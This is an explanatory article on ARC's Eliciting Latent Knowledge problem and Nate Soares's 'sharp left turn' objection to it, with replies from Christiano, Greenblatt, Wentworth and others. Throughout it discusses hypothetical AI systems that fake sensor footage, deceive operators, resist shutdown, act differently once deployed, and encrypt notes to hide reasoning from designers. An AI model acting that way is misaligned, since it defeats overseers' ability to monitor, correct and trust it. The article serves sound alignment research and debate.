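# Nate Soares's objection that Eliciting Latent Knowledge does not address the sharp left turn

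## What are Eliciting Latent Knowledge and the sharp left turn?

Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows, including facts that its human overseers cannot check. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical AI safety research group, posed the problem in December 2021. The "sharp left turn" is Nate Soares's name for a moment he expects in AI development, when a system's capabilities start to generalize far beyond its training but its alignment (its tendency to pursue what its designers intended) does not. In July 2022 Soares argued that most alignment research, including ELK, does not address it.

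Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to *The Problem* (MIRI, 2024), MIRI's research scientists expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. Paul Christiano and Ryan Greenblatt disagree with Soares. Christiano heads ARC and earlier led alignment work at OpenAI (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026). Greenblatt is an AI safety researcher who later co-wrote benchmarks for detecting when an AI has tampered with the measurements people use to judge it.

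### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets the problem in an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond from thieves. An AI operates the vault because it has too many sensors and actuators for a person to control. The AI is built around a predictor, a model that takes in what the camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions, then forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries those actions out. People judge which forecasts look good, and another model learns to imitate their judgments. The system searches through many action sequences, and the vault carries out the one that this second model scores highest.

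Plans are scored on the footage, so a plan that ends with a convincing fake on the pedestal scores as well as one that keeps the real diamond there. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) retells this in plain language, with a thief who tapes a photo of the diamond over the lens. The AI in that story need not be fooled and could easily stop the thief, but training has rewarded it for footage that people like, which the photo provides.

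But a predictor that can forecast the footage through an elaborate theft must, it seems, represent the theft somewhere in its internal computation, and that representation is the latent knowledge. ARC doesn't formally define "knowing". Its rough test is whether some feature of the model's computation tracks the fact and the model predicts better because of it. ARC proposes attaching a second output to the predictor, called the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the reporter answered "no", people could reject the plan without understanding how the trick worked.

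Whether this helps depends on which kind of reporter the training produces. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a thief who covers the camera with a screen that plays a film of the room with the diamond in place. On the first attempt the screen takes a second to go up, so the camera catches it. Each later attempt takes half as long. On the tenth, the screen goes up between two frames, and nobody watching the video could notice.

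Suppose the predictor represents the screen and the theft on every attempt. One possible reporter, the direct translator, converts that internal representation into human terms and answers that the diamond is gone on both the ninth and tenth attempts. Another, the human simulator, takes only the actions and the footage from the predictor and works out what a person would conclude from them, so on the tenth attempt its answer changes from "gone" to "still there".

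| | Ninth attempt | Tenth attempt |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | The thief takes the diamond | The thief takes the diamond |
| What the camera shows | The screen going up | An undisturbed diamond |
| Direct translator | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| Human simulator | "Gone" | "Safe" |

### Why the labels cannot tell the two reporters apart

The obvious way to get a direct translator is to train the reporter on questions people can answer confidently and hope its answers stay honest on harder ones. ARC starts from this strategy and shows where it can fail.

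The training set contains only situations that people fully understand, so the label a person gives each one is both correct and what a person would believe. The direct translator and the human simulator therefore both give the labeled answer in every training situation, and any measure of error that compares answers with labels is the same for both. Gradient descent adjusts a model's weights in small steps to reduce that error, so the labels provide no signal that favors one reporter over the other.

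Adding more labeled examples like the ninth attempt does not break the tie. Adding the tenth makes things worse, because a person would mark it "safe". The human simulator would reproduce that mistake and score perfectly, while the direct translator would lose points for a correct answer. Careless labeling therefore favors the human simulator. Even with careful labeling, the two reporters tie, so something other than the labels has to decide between them, such as which is simpler or takes less compute.

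*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns this reasoning into theorems. It models the AI, its environment and the grader of its answers as a diagram of causes and effects. If the grader makes mistakes in a pattern the AI can learn, every agent that performs optimally under that grading in all circumstances simulates the grader. If the grader makes no mistakes during training but would make some outside it, a training strategy that is indifferent between equally capable agents may still produce one that simulates the grader.

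The second theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it doesn't estimate how often training would go wrong. It also doesn't rule out methods that look inside the model and favor one reporter on grounds other than its answers, which is the kind of method ARC had been searching for.

### Builder and breaker

ARC's method is a game between a builder and a breaker, and one researcher can play both roles. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a possible world in which it would yield a bad reporter. The builder then either shows that the scenario is incoherent or proposes a new strategy. The breaker does not have to argue that the world is likely, only that nothing rules it out and that the reporter's answer in it is plainly wrong about something the model knows. Solutions also have to be competitive, meaning that they add only a little to the computation needed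 to train the AI without them.

In one round, the builder suggests that a human operator run the vault, invent ways to fool other people, and label the results, since the operator knows what really happened. The breaker responds by describing a reporter that simulates an extremely thorough human, one who checks for every trick a person might devise. This reporter would match all the operator's labels but miss an attack that exploited a fact about transistors that no human knows.

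So the builder turns from better data to a preference for simple reporters. A direct translator only has to find the diamond in the predictor's model of the world, while a human simulator has to carry a whole model of human reasoning. The breaker's answer is that the human model has a fixed size and the predictor's does not. If the predictor represents the world as atoms or fields, a translation from those into "diamond" and "room" could grow longer than a description of how people think. ARC calls the problem of matching the two sets of concepts ontology identification, and spent most of its report on it. (Friedl and colleagues set it aside by assuming that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables.)

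Another proposal penalizes a reporter for relying on the late stages of the predictor's computation, on the theory that the predictor must work out where the diamond is before it can work out what the camera will show. The breaker responds with a robber who tampers with the camera first and will steal the diamond only if no one can ever find out. The predictor can then work out what people will believe before it works out whether the theft goes ahead, so a reporter can answer "safe" using only the earlier stages.

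Christiano and colleagues focused on the worst case, even though most of these worlds may never arise. They feared that an alignment method good enough for human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, too quickly for anyone to replace it and perhaps with little warning. They wanted methods that would work however large models became and whatever they learned. Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that such a solution to ELK exists.

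ARC also thought an honest reporter might make it possible to build a reward that people would be happy for an AI to maximize. ARC conceded that this would not be enough, because an AI trained on a good reward could behave well in training and seek power once deployed. But it thought the techniques needed for ELK would probably apply to that danger too, since both problems require a way to prefer an honest system over a dishonest one with the same training score.

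In early 2022 ARC opened the game to outsiders. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in prizes and honorable mentions, but none of the proposals was a full solution. To win a prize, a proposal had to survive the counterexamples ARC had already published, and ARC then responded to the winning families of proposals with new counterexamples. The example of the thief with the ever-faster screen comes from one of these exchanges. The proposal was to penalize a reporter whose answers change sharply when the world has barely changed, as the human simulator's do between the ninth attempt and the tenth. ARC objected that small changes in the predictor's internal state may not correspond to small changes in the world. For example, if the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, inserting the word "not" changes the state only slightly but reverses what the sentence means.

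### The sharp left turn

ARC worries about methods that fail soon after AI reaches human level. In *A central AI alignment problem* (June 2022), Soares makes a much stronger claim. He predicts that some team will eventually build an AI that generalizes well enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology, to the point where it threatens the world more or less single-handedly. He thinks it will probably not need explicit training in its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the moon without generations of natural selection among rocket engineers. He expects the same leap in capabilities to show that the system's alignment was shallow.

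Soares argues that many different kinds of training teach a system the same general lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. He compares this to arithmetic, where a few simple laws explain countless separate facts about bags of apples. Because the lessons share a common structure, a system trained far enough in almost any direction tends to learn it. He calls this structure an attractor well, like a hollow that nearby objects roll into.

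Soares calls what the system uses its abilities for a "free parameter". Good reasoning serves one goal about as well as another, so becoming better at it does not bring the system's goals closer to the ones its designers had in mind. He also expects greater capability to weaken the safeguards that training put in place. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on, so a sufficiently capable system has a reason to avoid being shut down, whatever habits of deference it learned earlier.

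He illustrates this with an invented company, OpenMind, that trains its AI systems in video games and simulations. The systems follow objectives stated in English, let designated characters remove them from a game, and answer moral questions as well as they answer other questions. The staff conclude that alignment was easy. After the sharp left turn, the training that stopped the AI from convincing itself that bad situations are unlikely still works, but the training that made it accept shutdown stops working, and the AI begins to deceive its operators where deception is useful.

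Soares's central analogy is human evolution. Natural selection optimized our ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of their genes that they passed on, directly or through relatives. This produced hunger, sexual desire and other appetites that happened to serve that end. Apes could not have eaten or mated out of concern for their genes, because they could not reason about genes. Humans eventually came to understand genetic fitness but still did not adopt it as their aim. They invented condoms, and they would resist anyone who told them to give up enjoying food and calculate their fitness instead. Similarly, an AI system may come to understand what its training was for and still not be motivated by it.

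This is one historical case, and Soares grants an important difference from AI development, which is that people can foresee the problem and adjust their training methods, while natural selection could not. He thinks this gives people a better chance, but he does not find the current proposals promising. He also says that he is summarizing his view more than arguing for it.

The sharp left turn involves an AI gaining intelligence general enough to be dangerous, of the sort that humans have and chimpanzees lack. Soares writes that this could happen through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly redesigns itself to be more intelligent, but it does not have to, since humans outstripped every other animal without being able to redesign their own minds. He expects systems to improve on various measures of alignment before the turn, so good behavior up to that point is little evidence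 against his prediction. He admits that this is inconvenient, because skeptics are liable to stay skeptical until it is too late. He says that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and perhaps so could seeing AI pass certain thresholds of capability without the turn occurring.

Soares allows that a solution could either keep a system aligned while its capabilities make the leap or align it afterwards.

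## Why does Soares think ELK leaves out the hard part?

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, published on July 12, 2022, Soares asked whether about a dozen alignment proposals would help with a sharp left turn, and he thought most would not. Much of it consists of short dialogues between Soares and imaginary versions of other researchers. He discusses ELK with an imaginary Ryan Greenblatt rather than an imaginary Christiano because Christiano was on vacation the last time Soares tried to understand ELK.

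Soares warns that the imaginary researchers in his dialogues are not the real ones, and that he has probably misunderstood some proposals or made them stupider than they are. He showed a few of the dialogues to the people concerned but published without hearing from most of them. He also says he is showing readers how he thinks, not giving a full argument, so the steps below partly reconstruct his reasoning.

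### The plan that Soares criticizes

In the imaginary Greenblatt's plan, developers train an AI until it becomes an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI about as broadly capable as a person. They also train a reporter, the "ELK head", to tell them as soon as the AI starts to do things like contemplate deception. An adversary uses what the reporter reveals to bring out the bad behavior during training, where gradient descent can correct it. He doesn't think this is asking for much, because if gradient descent can find an intelligent system, a similar search, with a little cleverness, should be able to find a decoder for it.

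ARC's own report describes something narrower than the three-part plan. Christiano and colleagues wanted answers about the outside world, such as whether the camera shows what is really happening in the room. They contrasted these with claims about what the AI is "trying" to do or whether it is "lying". In the report's vault example, people use the answers to reject bad plans, which requires neither an adversary nor retraining the AI. An objection to the three-part plan may therefore not apply to ARC's version, and some steps of Soares's argument apply to it better than others.

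### The argument, step by step

Soares sets aside whether anyone could build the reporter and the adversary. He supposes that developers have both and are using them to train an AI when it takes the sharp left turn. The AI is now dangerously capable, and misalignments that it had never noticed in itself start to matter. The developers have to remove them, and Soares gives reasons to think that they would fail:

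1. The AI's latest abilities may have come from something other than gradient descent.
2. If so, exposing bad behavior to gradient descent may not correct it, at least not quickly or easily.
3. The AI's concepts may also change so fast that the reporter can no longer interpret them.
4. Either the reporter falls behind these changes or it keeps up.
   - If it falls behind, the developers lose their view of what the AI knows.
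   - If it keeps up, it has become very capable itself, and the developers need a way to keep it honest through its own sharp left turn.
5. Keeping a very capable system honest through a sharp left turn is the kind of problem the developers started with, and the plan contains no method for it.
6. So the plan fails to address the problem whether or not the reporter keeps up.

Soares supports the first step with an example from human history. Once our ancestors became intelligent enough, their technological knowledge grew rapidly, and it accumulated in their culture rather than in their genes. He expects something similar of an AI, which could gain many new abilities by means other than the training meant to shape its goals.

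He defends this premise more fully in a separate dialogue with an imaginary Vivek Hebbar, another alignment researcher. The imaginary Hebbar suggests that each step of gradient descent teaches an AI a little about how to achieve things and a little about what to value, so enough training on the right objective should produce a capable, aligned system. Soares replies that this works only if all of the AI's cognitive gains come from training. He expects an AI to "snowball" instead, gaining abilities that help it gain more, without becoming better aligned.

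The SmartVault can illustrate this, though Soares does not use it. Suppose the AI that runs the vault keeps notes on what its locks and sensors do, and uses those notes to work out new ways of controlling the building. It can now stage thefts that it could not have staged last week, even though nobody has updated its weights. The developers can still use gradient descent to change the AI, but they have to find and correct the problem before the AI acts on what it has learned.

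These first two steps are a stronger objection to the adversary than to the reporter. If the reporter still answered that the diamond was gone, the vault's owners could reject the AI's plan without correcting the AI. Soares needs the rest of the argument for his objection to apply to ELK as ARC described it.

### Reading a mind that has changed

Soares explains the third step with an analogy in which scientists scan the brains of mammals throughout their evolution and want the mammals to end up caring about inclusive genetic fitness. The scientists can see hunger instincts in the early mammals, but these animals are not yet intelligent enough to represent genetic fitness. So the scientists decide to wait to fix the mammals' motives until the mammals can understand the idea of eating in order to reproduce.

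The work goes well for a long time. The scientists decode most of the visual cortex and can tell roughly what an animal is picturing, and their tools still work on primates. Then the primates take a sharp left turn. They invent an internal language and many abstract concepts, and the scientists' visual tools are of little use for following thoughts about a subject like topology. The scientists had postponed the fix until the animals could understand genetic fitness, but by then they can no longer read the animals' thoughts.

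Soares thinks the reporter's abilities are also liable to "fall off a cliff" just as the AI starts to generalize far beyond its training. In the vault, the reporter might have learned which part of the AI's internal state tracks the diamond. After the turn, the AI might reason about the room using physics it invented itself, and that part of its state would no longer track anything. The reporter would keep reading that part and might answer "safe" when the pedestal was empty. ARC had already worried about predictors whose concepts don't match human ones. Soares adds that the mismatch could appear suddenly, even if the reporter had worked well until then.

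Soares's analogy allows that studying today's systems could still be useful. Ben West, commenting on Soares's post, asked whether Soares meant that scientists could understand a chimpanzee's brain perfectly and still completely fail to predict human behavior. Rob Bensinger, who helped write and edit the post, thought that was too strong. As he understood Soares, researchers were not making meaningful progress toward a deep understanding of even current AI systems, and much other alignment work assumed that no transition like the one from chimpanzees to humans was coming. He added that once someone builds the equivalent of a human, people will have little time to align it before the technology spreads and someone destroys the world by accident. Even if human-like minds were easier to understand than chimpanzee-like ones, he wrote, this would be a new problem with a much shorter deadline.

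### A reporter that keeps up

In the other half of the dilemma, the reporter can still interpret the AI after the turn. Soares argues that the reporter would then be decoding an alien mind that is probably huge and messy. He thinks this would take a lot of capability, quite plausibly of a kind that humanity will first get from systems that have already taken a sharp left turn. If the reporter also takes the turn, the developers must keep it reporting accurately and willing to accept correction, as they wanted to with the AI.

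In ARC's vault example, a reporter that had mastered the AI's new physics could work out where the diamond was. It would presumably also be good at predicting what the owners would believe, so it could still be either a direct translator, which reports where the diamond is, or a human simulator, which reports what the owners would believe. Beyond this example, Soares also worries that a highly capable reporter might develop aims of its own and mislead people to serve them.

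This half of the argument depends on how much of the AI the reporter has to understand. The imaginary Greenblatt asks the reporter to notice the AI contemplating deception, which could require following a good deal of the AI's reasoning. In ARC's example, the reporter has to say where a diamond is. It might be able to track that one fact without decoding the AI's whole mind, a possibility Soares does not discuss. He also says that decoding the AI is "liable" to require a lot of capability, not that it must.

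He is much less cautious about the plan, which he thinks makes sense only if most capability gains come from "the slow grind of gradient descent" and AI systems never take a sharp left turn. Since he expects them to take one, he describes the plan as "assuming its way clean out of reality". Without that assumption, he sees little left besides training the AI, before the turn, on cases where it knows it is departing from its goal. Developers would then have to hope that the training generalizes or that the AI won't fight back.

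### What would count as addressing the problem

Soares asks whether a plan would help with the sharp left turn if it succeeded on its own terms. He expects ELK to fail, as he does nearly everything on his list, but that is not his only reason for dismissing it.

Soares thinks Truthful AI also fails this test. The proposal, which he attributes to an imaginary Owen Cotton-Barratt, is to train AI systems to be truthful and then ask them whether they are plotting anything. Soares asks how developers would make an AI truthful and keep it truthful after the sharp left turn. For the proposal to help, truthfulness would have to be more likely to survive the turn than other desirable traits.

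Soares compares truthfulness with filling the universe with diamonds, a goal that is much easier to define and is unrelated to the diamond in ELK's vault example. A diamond is carbon atoms in a certain lattice, while truthfulness depends on what the operators believe and which translations of the AI's concepts would manipulate them. Soares says people have basically no idea how to build an AI that would keep making diamonds after the sharp left turn. He argues that proposing a truthful AI therefore assumes a solution to an even harder problem, and he thinks developers would face the same problem with a highly capable reporter.

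Cotton-Barratt replied in the comments that Truthful AI had never been an attempt to solve the hard part of alignment. He thought it could prepare society for harder challenges and bring in talented people who would not otherwise work on alignment. He also expected some of the hard parts of the two problems to overlap.

One proposal that passes the test comes from John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who studies "natural abstractions". Wentworth suspects that the structure of the world largely determines which concepts are useful, and that concepts have a common format as a result. People who understood that format well enough might be able to find familiar concepts even in an AI that thinks very differently from them. Soares doubts the hypothesis, but if it were right, people could identify an AI's concepts after the turn, even as the AI changed how it represents the world. Soares considers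 this the first step toward directing the AI at a goal of their choice.

Soares's support for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, is more conditional. He thinks it would solve the hard problem only if the tools still worked on fairly difficult concepts after the turn, if the AI's design made it easy to aim the AI at a chosen concept, and if people understood the AI well enough to aim it. He is skeptical of all three but still wants more people to work on interpretability. He would count a serious effort to meet these conditions as a real attempt to solve the hard problem, even if it were unlikely to succeed.

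Soares contrasts these attempts with plans to avoid the problem. Eric Drexler proposed dividing AI work among many narrow services, none of which would be a general agent with its own goals. Soares understands this as a way to avoid relying on an AI that has gone through the sharp left turn. He is glad that some people pursue such plans, but he does not count them as work on the problem.

Soares rates ELK poorly, listing it among at least nine approaches that he thinks either assume the key problems away or hope to avoid facing them. The list also includes Drexler's services, Truthful AI and "superbabies". He calls everyone whose plan he discusses commendable, and he approves in general of work on other real problems because he does not think solving the sharp left turn would be enough by itself. But he does not exempt ELK from his criticism.

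Soares does not compare the two versions of ELK, but ARC's seems to do better on the test than the imaginary Greenblatt's. The three-part plan could succeed throughout ordinary training and still leave developers with no way to handle an AI that had gained its abilities some other way. A full solution to ontology identification, by contrast, would let people find a human concept such as "diamond" inside a system that thinks in unfamiliar terms, which is much of what Soares admires in Wentworth's proposal.

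### The September follow-up

On September 29, 2022, Soares published a longer account of Greenblatt's actual research plan as it stood that April. He wrote up his understanding, showed it to Greenblatt, argued with him about it, and repeated the process several times. Christiano commented on early versions. The account is still Soares's understanding of the plan, but the people he was criticizing had much more input into it than into the July dialogue.

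Soares finds three assumptions in the plan:

- Something like gradient descent, adjusting the parameters of a fixed design, will produce the first AGIs.
- Developers will be able to choose how they train those AGIs, and to train them for almost any objective without falling behind competitors.
- Something like gradient descent will drive most of the gains in capability.

Greenblatt had some hope of extending the plan to other sources of capability, but Soares had not understood how.

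Given these assumptions, the plan starts from an ideal case in which developers have a perfect objective and help from the Devil, a perfect adversary who can always find the inputs that make the AI behave worst by that objective. Gradient descent then corrects the AI's behavior on those inputs. Nobody has such an objective or adversary, so the hope is that ELK can replace both by letting developers correct misbehavior as soon as the AI itself knows about it.

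The adversary still has a difficult job, because an AI might behave well in training and misbehave only once it can tell that people have deployed it and will not shut it down. Fake inputs may never be convincing enough to trigger the misbehavior. Soares mentions faking the AI's internal states as a possible alternative. The plan aims only for an AI that works well in situations like those in training and avoids catastrophe elsewhere.

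Soares objects to nearly every part. He says the limited scope sidesteps much of the problem. He doubts that developers will get to choose the training method, since the first AGI might come out of an experimental new setup. He also doubts that training purely on the objective they want for deployment would produce an AGI at all. As in July, he suspects that gradient descent will not be the main source of new capabilities near the end. He doubts that an adversary could keep an AGI from telling training from deployment, or that a reporter could keep pace with an AGI well enough to replace the perfect objective and the Devil. If a reporter could, he would begin to suspect that it contained dangerous machinery with its own alignment problem.

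He then looked for a conditional statement that both sides might accept, even if they disagreed about whether its conditions held. In simplified wording, the conditions are:

- **A:** Gradient descent on a good objective cannot quickly and easily bring the goals of early AGIs close enough to the intended ones.
- **B:** For humanity to survive, people must use early AGIs for high-stakes work in situations unlike their training.
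- **C:** Adversarial training cannot keep early AGIs from telling deployment from training.
- **D:** The AGI's critical outputs are easy to tell apart from all its others, for example because they offer it the universe on a platter.
- **E:** Early AGIs can gain significant capabilities outside their training distribution by means other than more gradient descent.

Soares's statement combines them like this:

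If **A or (B and (C or D)) or E**, then Christiano's family of plans does not provide much hope.

The wording leaves some doubt about where D belongs, because one could also read the conditions as "A or (B and C) or D or E", in which case D alone would make the plans fail. Soares indents C and D beneath B, which supports the grouping above. That grouping also makes more sense, because an AI that never does high-stakes work has few critical outputs to recognize.

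On this reading, anyone who accepts the statement and still has much hope for the plans must reject both A and E. They must also reject either B or both C and D. E comes closest to the sharp left turn, and it is sufficient on its own. Greenblatt tentatively accepted the statement, while Christiano did not.

None of the five conditions mentions the reporter. Even if someone solved ELK completely, the plans would still have little hope according to Soares's statement if E were true. The statement therefore makes his complaint that ELK leaves out the hard part more directly than the July dilemma, which depends on the reporter either failing or becoming dangerous.

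In a postscript, Soares repeats that the whole scheme assumes capabilities will not start to generalize far beyond training, and that the point when they do is "precisely when things start to get scary". But he now grants, as he had not in July, that the plan's way of dividing up the problem captures difficult alignment problems, such as keeping an AGI from working out that it has been deployed and building a reporter that can withstand superintelligent adversaries. He still thinks these are the wrong problems to attack, partly because they are so difficult. He expects researchers to solve toy versions, but he does not expect those solutions to hold up against the kind of opposition the real plan would face.

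## How did Paul Christiano and Ryan Greenblatt reply?

Christiano replied to *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* in a July 2022 comment. He mainly complained that Soares had not described the danger concretely enough for anyone to check whether ELK would survive it. Soares had described new ways for an AI to gain abilities but said little about why existing alignment work couldn't handle them. Christiano didn't think it helped to talk about a "capabilities well" until someone explained what the well looks like and why it poses problems that gradient descent does not.

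Christiano wrote that ARC's researchers write down specific ways an ability could keep working far outside training. An AI might have a causal model of the world that holds everywhere, reason from true premises through ever longer chains of logic, or keep learning by trial and error after deployment. For each case, they ask whether a proposed alignment method would keep working too. They list the cases where it wouldn't and concentrate on those that known techniques seem least likely to fix. Christiano guessed that Soares was doing something similar but less formal and had made a mistake, though he couldn't be sure because Soares did most of this thinking in private.

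### Abilities that gradient descent did not teach

Christiano agrees with Soares that an AI could gain abilities from something other than gradient descent. He lists four ways it could happen:

- The AI might run its own internal search, for example for hypotheses that fit its data or strategies that work.
- Patterns of thought inside the AI might compete, and the ones that gain power might come to dominate its behavior, even if the AI never predicted that they would work well.
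- The AI might reason about how to think better and choose its mental steps by their expected results.
- The AI might start using new algorithms that carry alignment risks of their own.

He thinks some of these are real problems, but none looks to him like a reason to give up on the approach.

When a model runs its own internal search, the original alignment problem recurs one level down, because gradient descent is already a search for a model that performs well. Developers can't apply their alignment methods to the inner search directly, so gradient descent has to train the model to align it. This requires that training reward an aligned search, and that an aligned search be nearly as easy to learn as an unaligned one. Christiano tentatively thought that ARC's ideas about ontology identification would meet the first requirement if they worked at all. He found it hard to say much about the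 second before ARC had a clearer scheme, though he saw no reason in principle why it should be hard to meet. He was also not very worried that the inner search might not use gradient descent, because he considered gradient descent among the hardest kinds of search to deal with, and ARC tried not to rely on its peculiarities.

Competition among patterns of thought is trickier because nobody directs it. Christiano compared it to ideas that spread through a culture because they are good at spreading, and that eventually override people's goals. In an extreme case, a large enough network might be catastrophically misaligned before any training, solely from selection among patterns of activity during a single pass through the network. He suggested training the model to run deliberate searches that are more powerful than this accidental selection, which seemed to him tough but not obviously impossible.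 He said a larger ARC would already be working on it, but he gave it low priority because it was so remote from existing systems.

These answers weaken Soares's claim that the plan assumes such gains won't happen, since Christiano had at least sketched responses to several of them. But the responses mostly depend on ARC solving problems that it had not solved. They also barely address Soares's worry that developers might not be able to correct a newly capable AI quickly.

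### Would an aligned model stay aligned?

Christiano relies on the AI to protect its own alignment if it improves its thinking or designs new algorithms. He hopes that if developers have succeeded up to that point, the AI will want its new ways of thinking to be aligned too and will work to keep them that way. In his version of Soares's evolution analogy, if humans had cared about the amount of human DNA in the universe, they would have used whatever deliberate control they had over their culture to produce more of it, and the abilities they gained from culture would have served that goal.

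The AI might try to stay aligned and fail. People who want humanity to flourish may still build an AI that wants paperclips, and an AI could make the same kind of mistake when it adopts a new way of thinking. Christiano calls this a real problem, but he expects an aligned AI to recognize it and work on it. He would try to leave such an AI in a good position to solve alignment problems, as he would for future humans who run into them. He expects AI to make the new problems arrive sooner but also to speed up the solutions. He also knew of no general argument that new algorithms would be much harder to align than existing ones.

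In November 2022 a group of researchers proposed a plan based on this hope and quoted Christiano's comment in support. Developers would look for a model with beneficial goals before the sharp left turn, starting over whenever they found bad goals or early signs of deception. The model would then preserve its goals through the turn. ELK would help in the search by revealing what goals the model believed it had. The plan could still work if ELK failed during the turn, as long as developers could trust the model by then.

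The group thought the plan could fail if the model was bad at introspection and missed subtle changes in its goals, or if it became able to reflect on its goals only during the turn, when it was too late. The group thought some ability to reflect would probably come earlier. For instance, many people who aren't generally good at planning can predict that going to Las Vegas might make them gamblers.

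One commenter objected that the plan missed the main danger. The model might keep the same goals and still stop doing what people want once it finds a better way to achieve them. Suppose the AI in ARC's vault has the goal of making the camera show a diamond. While it is too weak to fake the footage, its best option is to guard the real diamond, so it looks perfectly aligned. Once it can produce a convincing fake, it no longer needs the diamond. Its goal has not changed, and helping it preserve that goal would make matters worse.

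This is close to Soares's own analogy, in which humans kept their sexual desire when they invented condoms.

Paul Christiano and Ryan Greenblatt accepted much of the objection. One thought that a model sufficiently aligned with the goal of helping people would ask for feedback when its concepts changed. The other acknowledged that Eliciting Latent Knowledge did not address the problem because it assumed that the model had the right goals to begin with.

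Christiano's hope also applies only if alignment has succeeded so far. He could reply that the vault AI that cares about footage was never aligned. But developers would have to tell it apart from an AI that cares about the diamond while both behave identically. The kind of reporter ARC wanted could expose a plan to fake the footage once the AI proposed it. It would not necessarily show beforehand which goal the AI had, because ARC meant it to answer questions about the diamond.

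### Can the reporter follow the model?

Soares had argued that the reporter would either lose track of the AI's concepts or become so capable that developers had to align it too. Christiano replied to the first concern that ARC wants to update the reporter as gradient descent changes the model. Its researchers usually think about one training step at a time, asking how to find a good reporter after the step if they had one before it. If they could always do this, the reporter could follow the model through any number of steps, even to concepts that no human has. The scientists in Soares's analogy would then adapt their brain-scanning tools with every generation, rather than find out at the end that the tools couldn't read thoughts about topology.

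Christiano therefore couldn't see what Soares was adding. Soares seemed to be saying only that ARC might fail to solve ELK, or repeating that the model could learn things by means other than gradient descent. Christiano granted that someone could reasonably find ARC's hopes for solving ELK too vague to engage with, since he felt much the same about Soares's arguments. He wanted to discuss what the AI was computing, why that computation would stay accurate in unfamiliar situations, and whether the reporter would stay accurate too. When he worked through examples like this, he found no big obstacles.

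Another commenter offered an example of the kind Christiano was asking for, without claiming that it was likely. Developers freeze a language model's weights and give it goals, computing power and somewhere to store text. The model writes down hypotheses, tests them and records the results, then uses its notes to write better prompts for itself. Like the vault AI that keeps notes, it could become much more capable with no further training, and a reporter whose weights were also frozen might not keep up with it. The model might also write its notes in a code of its own. The commenter compared it to an immortal scientist with a poor memory who is locked in an escape room and encrypts his notes so that the room's designer can't read them.

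Christiano's account of the single training step doesn't cover this case, because there is no training step. The reporter might still work. To predict where the diamond will be, the model has to use its notes, so the answer may still show up in the internal state the reporter reads. But the reporter learned to read that state before the notes existed, and the model may now represent the diamond differently.

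Christiano also rejected the idea that a reporter that keeps up with the predictor must itself be a powerful AI. He wrote that the reporter "is not some other AI looking at your predictor" and trying to decode it, though he allowed that the words were vague enough to fit. The reporter is an extra output of the predictor, so it can use what the predictor has already worked out. If the predictor invents new physics to track the diamond, the reporter doesn't have to reinvent it, only translate the result into an answer about the diamond.

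That is a good reason to doubt that the reporter must go through its own sharp left turn. But it doesn't settle how much capability the translation would take, and ARC itself had worried that translating an unfamiliar picture of the world into human terms could be very complicated.

He anticipated the objection that ARC can only test its methods on kinds of thinking that people understand. He replied that researchers could take something people know about reasoning and ask whether a method would still work if nobody had discovered it. They could also imagine an AI that relies on unknown facts about physics or mathematics. He added that most of ARC's proposals don't depend on people being able to explain why the AI's thinking works. For example, he saw no obvious reason why a preference for reporters that need little computation would fail just when people can no longer understand the AI's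 thinking.

A separate commenter from ARC's side accepted part of Soares's conclusion, saying that ELK was not meant to address the sharp left turn as they understood it. They saw ELK as an ingredient of "outer alignment", which means giving an AI the right training objective. They placed the sharp left turn roughly under "inner alignment", which means ensuring that the AI actually pursues that objective. They also said that Soares had misdescribed ELK. ARC didn't think people could rely on ELK to ask an AI whether it was being deceptive, because the AI might not know. ARC hoped to get answers to a narrow set of questions that would be enough to judge an action's consequences.

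Another commenter from ARC's side replied that the sharp left turn mattered to ELK too, because it might stop a reporter's honesty from carrying over from questions humans can answer to questions they can't. The second commenter suspected that ARC and Soares would disagree about whether anyone could solve ELK, not just about whether a solution would be enough.

### Wentworth and the argument over concreteness

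Christiano wanted researchers to find the hardest concrete problems they could understand and make progress on those. John Wentworth, whose work on natural abstractions Soares had praised, thought Christiano was himself assuming away a difficulty. He suspected that making the problem concrete might be the hard part. If so, researchers who worked only on what they could already describe clearly might make progress on everything else too slowly to matter.

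Wentworth preferred to look for similar failures across many strategies and try to describe precisely what they had in common. He thought that once researchers had a good intuition about where the bottleneck was, they should mostly ignore strategies that didn't address it, even before anyone could state it formally. He compared Christiano's approach to refusing to form any opinion about an updated Covid vaccine until a large clinical trial had finished. He also thought this approach would systematically produce strategies that ignored unknown risks. He called that the opposite of a "security mindset", the habit of looking for ways a system's hidden assumptions could fail.

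Christiano replied that an account of a difficulty could be "concrete" without being formalized. He meant that people should be able to give examples of the difficulty, explain why it makes particular approaches fail, and point to where it would appear in a plan. They should also be willing to change their minds if it didn't appear there. By that standard, researchers already had concrete accounts of several dangers, such as an AI behaving well only to deceive its trainers or having concepts that don't match human ones.

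Christiano said he would have agreed with Wentworth if researchers had studied many plausible strategies, seen them fail in similar ways, and introduced the idea of a sharp left turn to explain the pattern. But he said existing strategies failed for more basic reasons, and he knew of none that survived every concrete difficulty and then failed for a vaguer reason that people would call a sharp left turn. He didn't think Soares had claimed to derive the idea from such cases, and he allowed that a good argument could reveal a problem without them. But he thought Soares's argument had "fatal holes" hidden by its vagueness.

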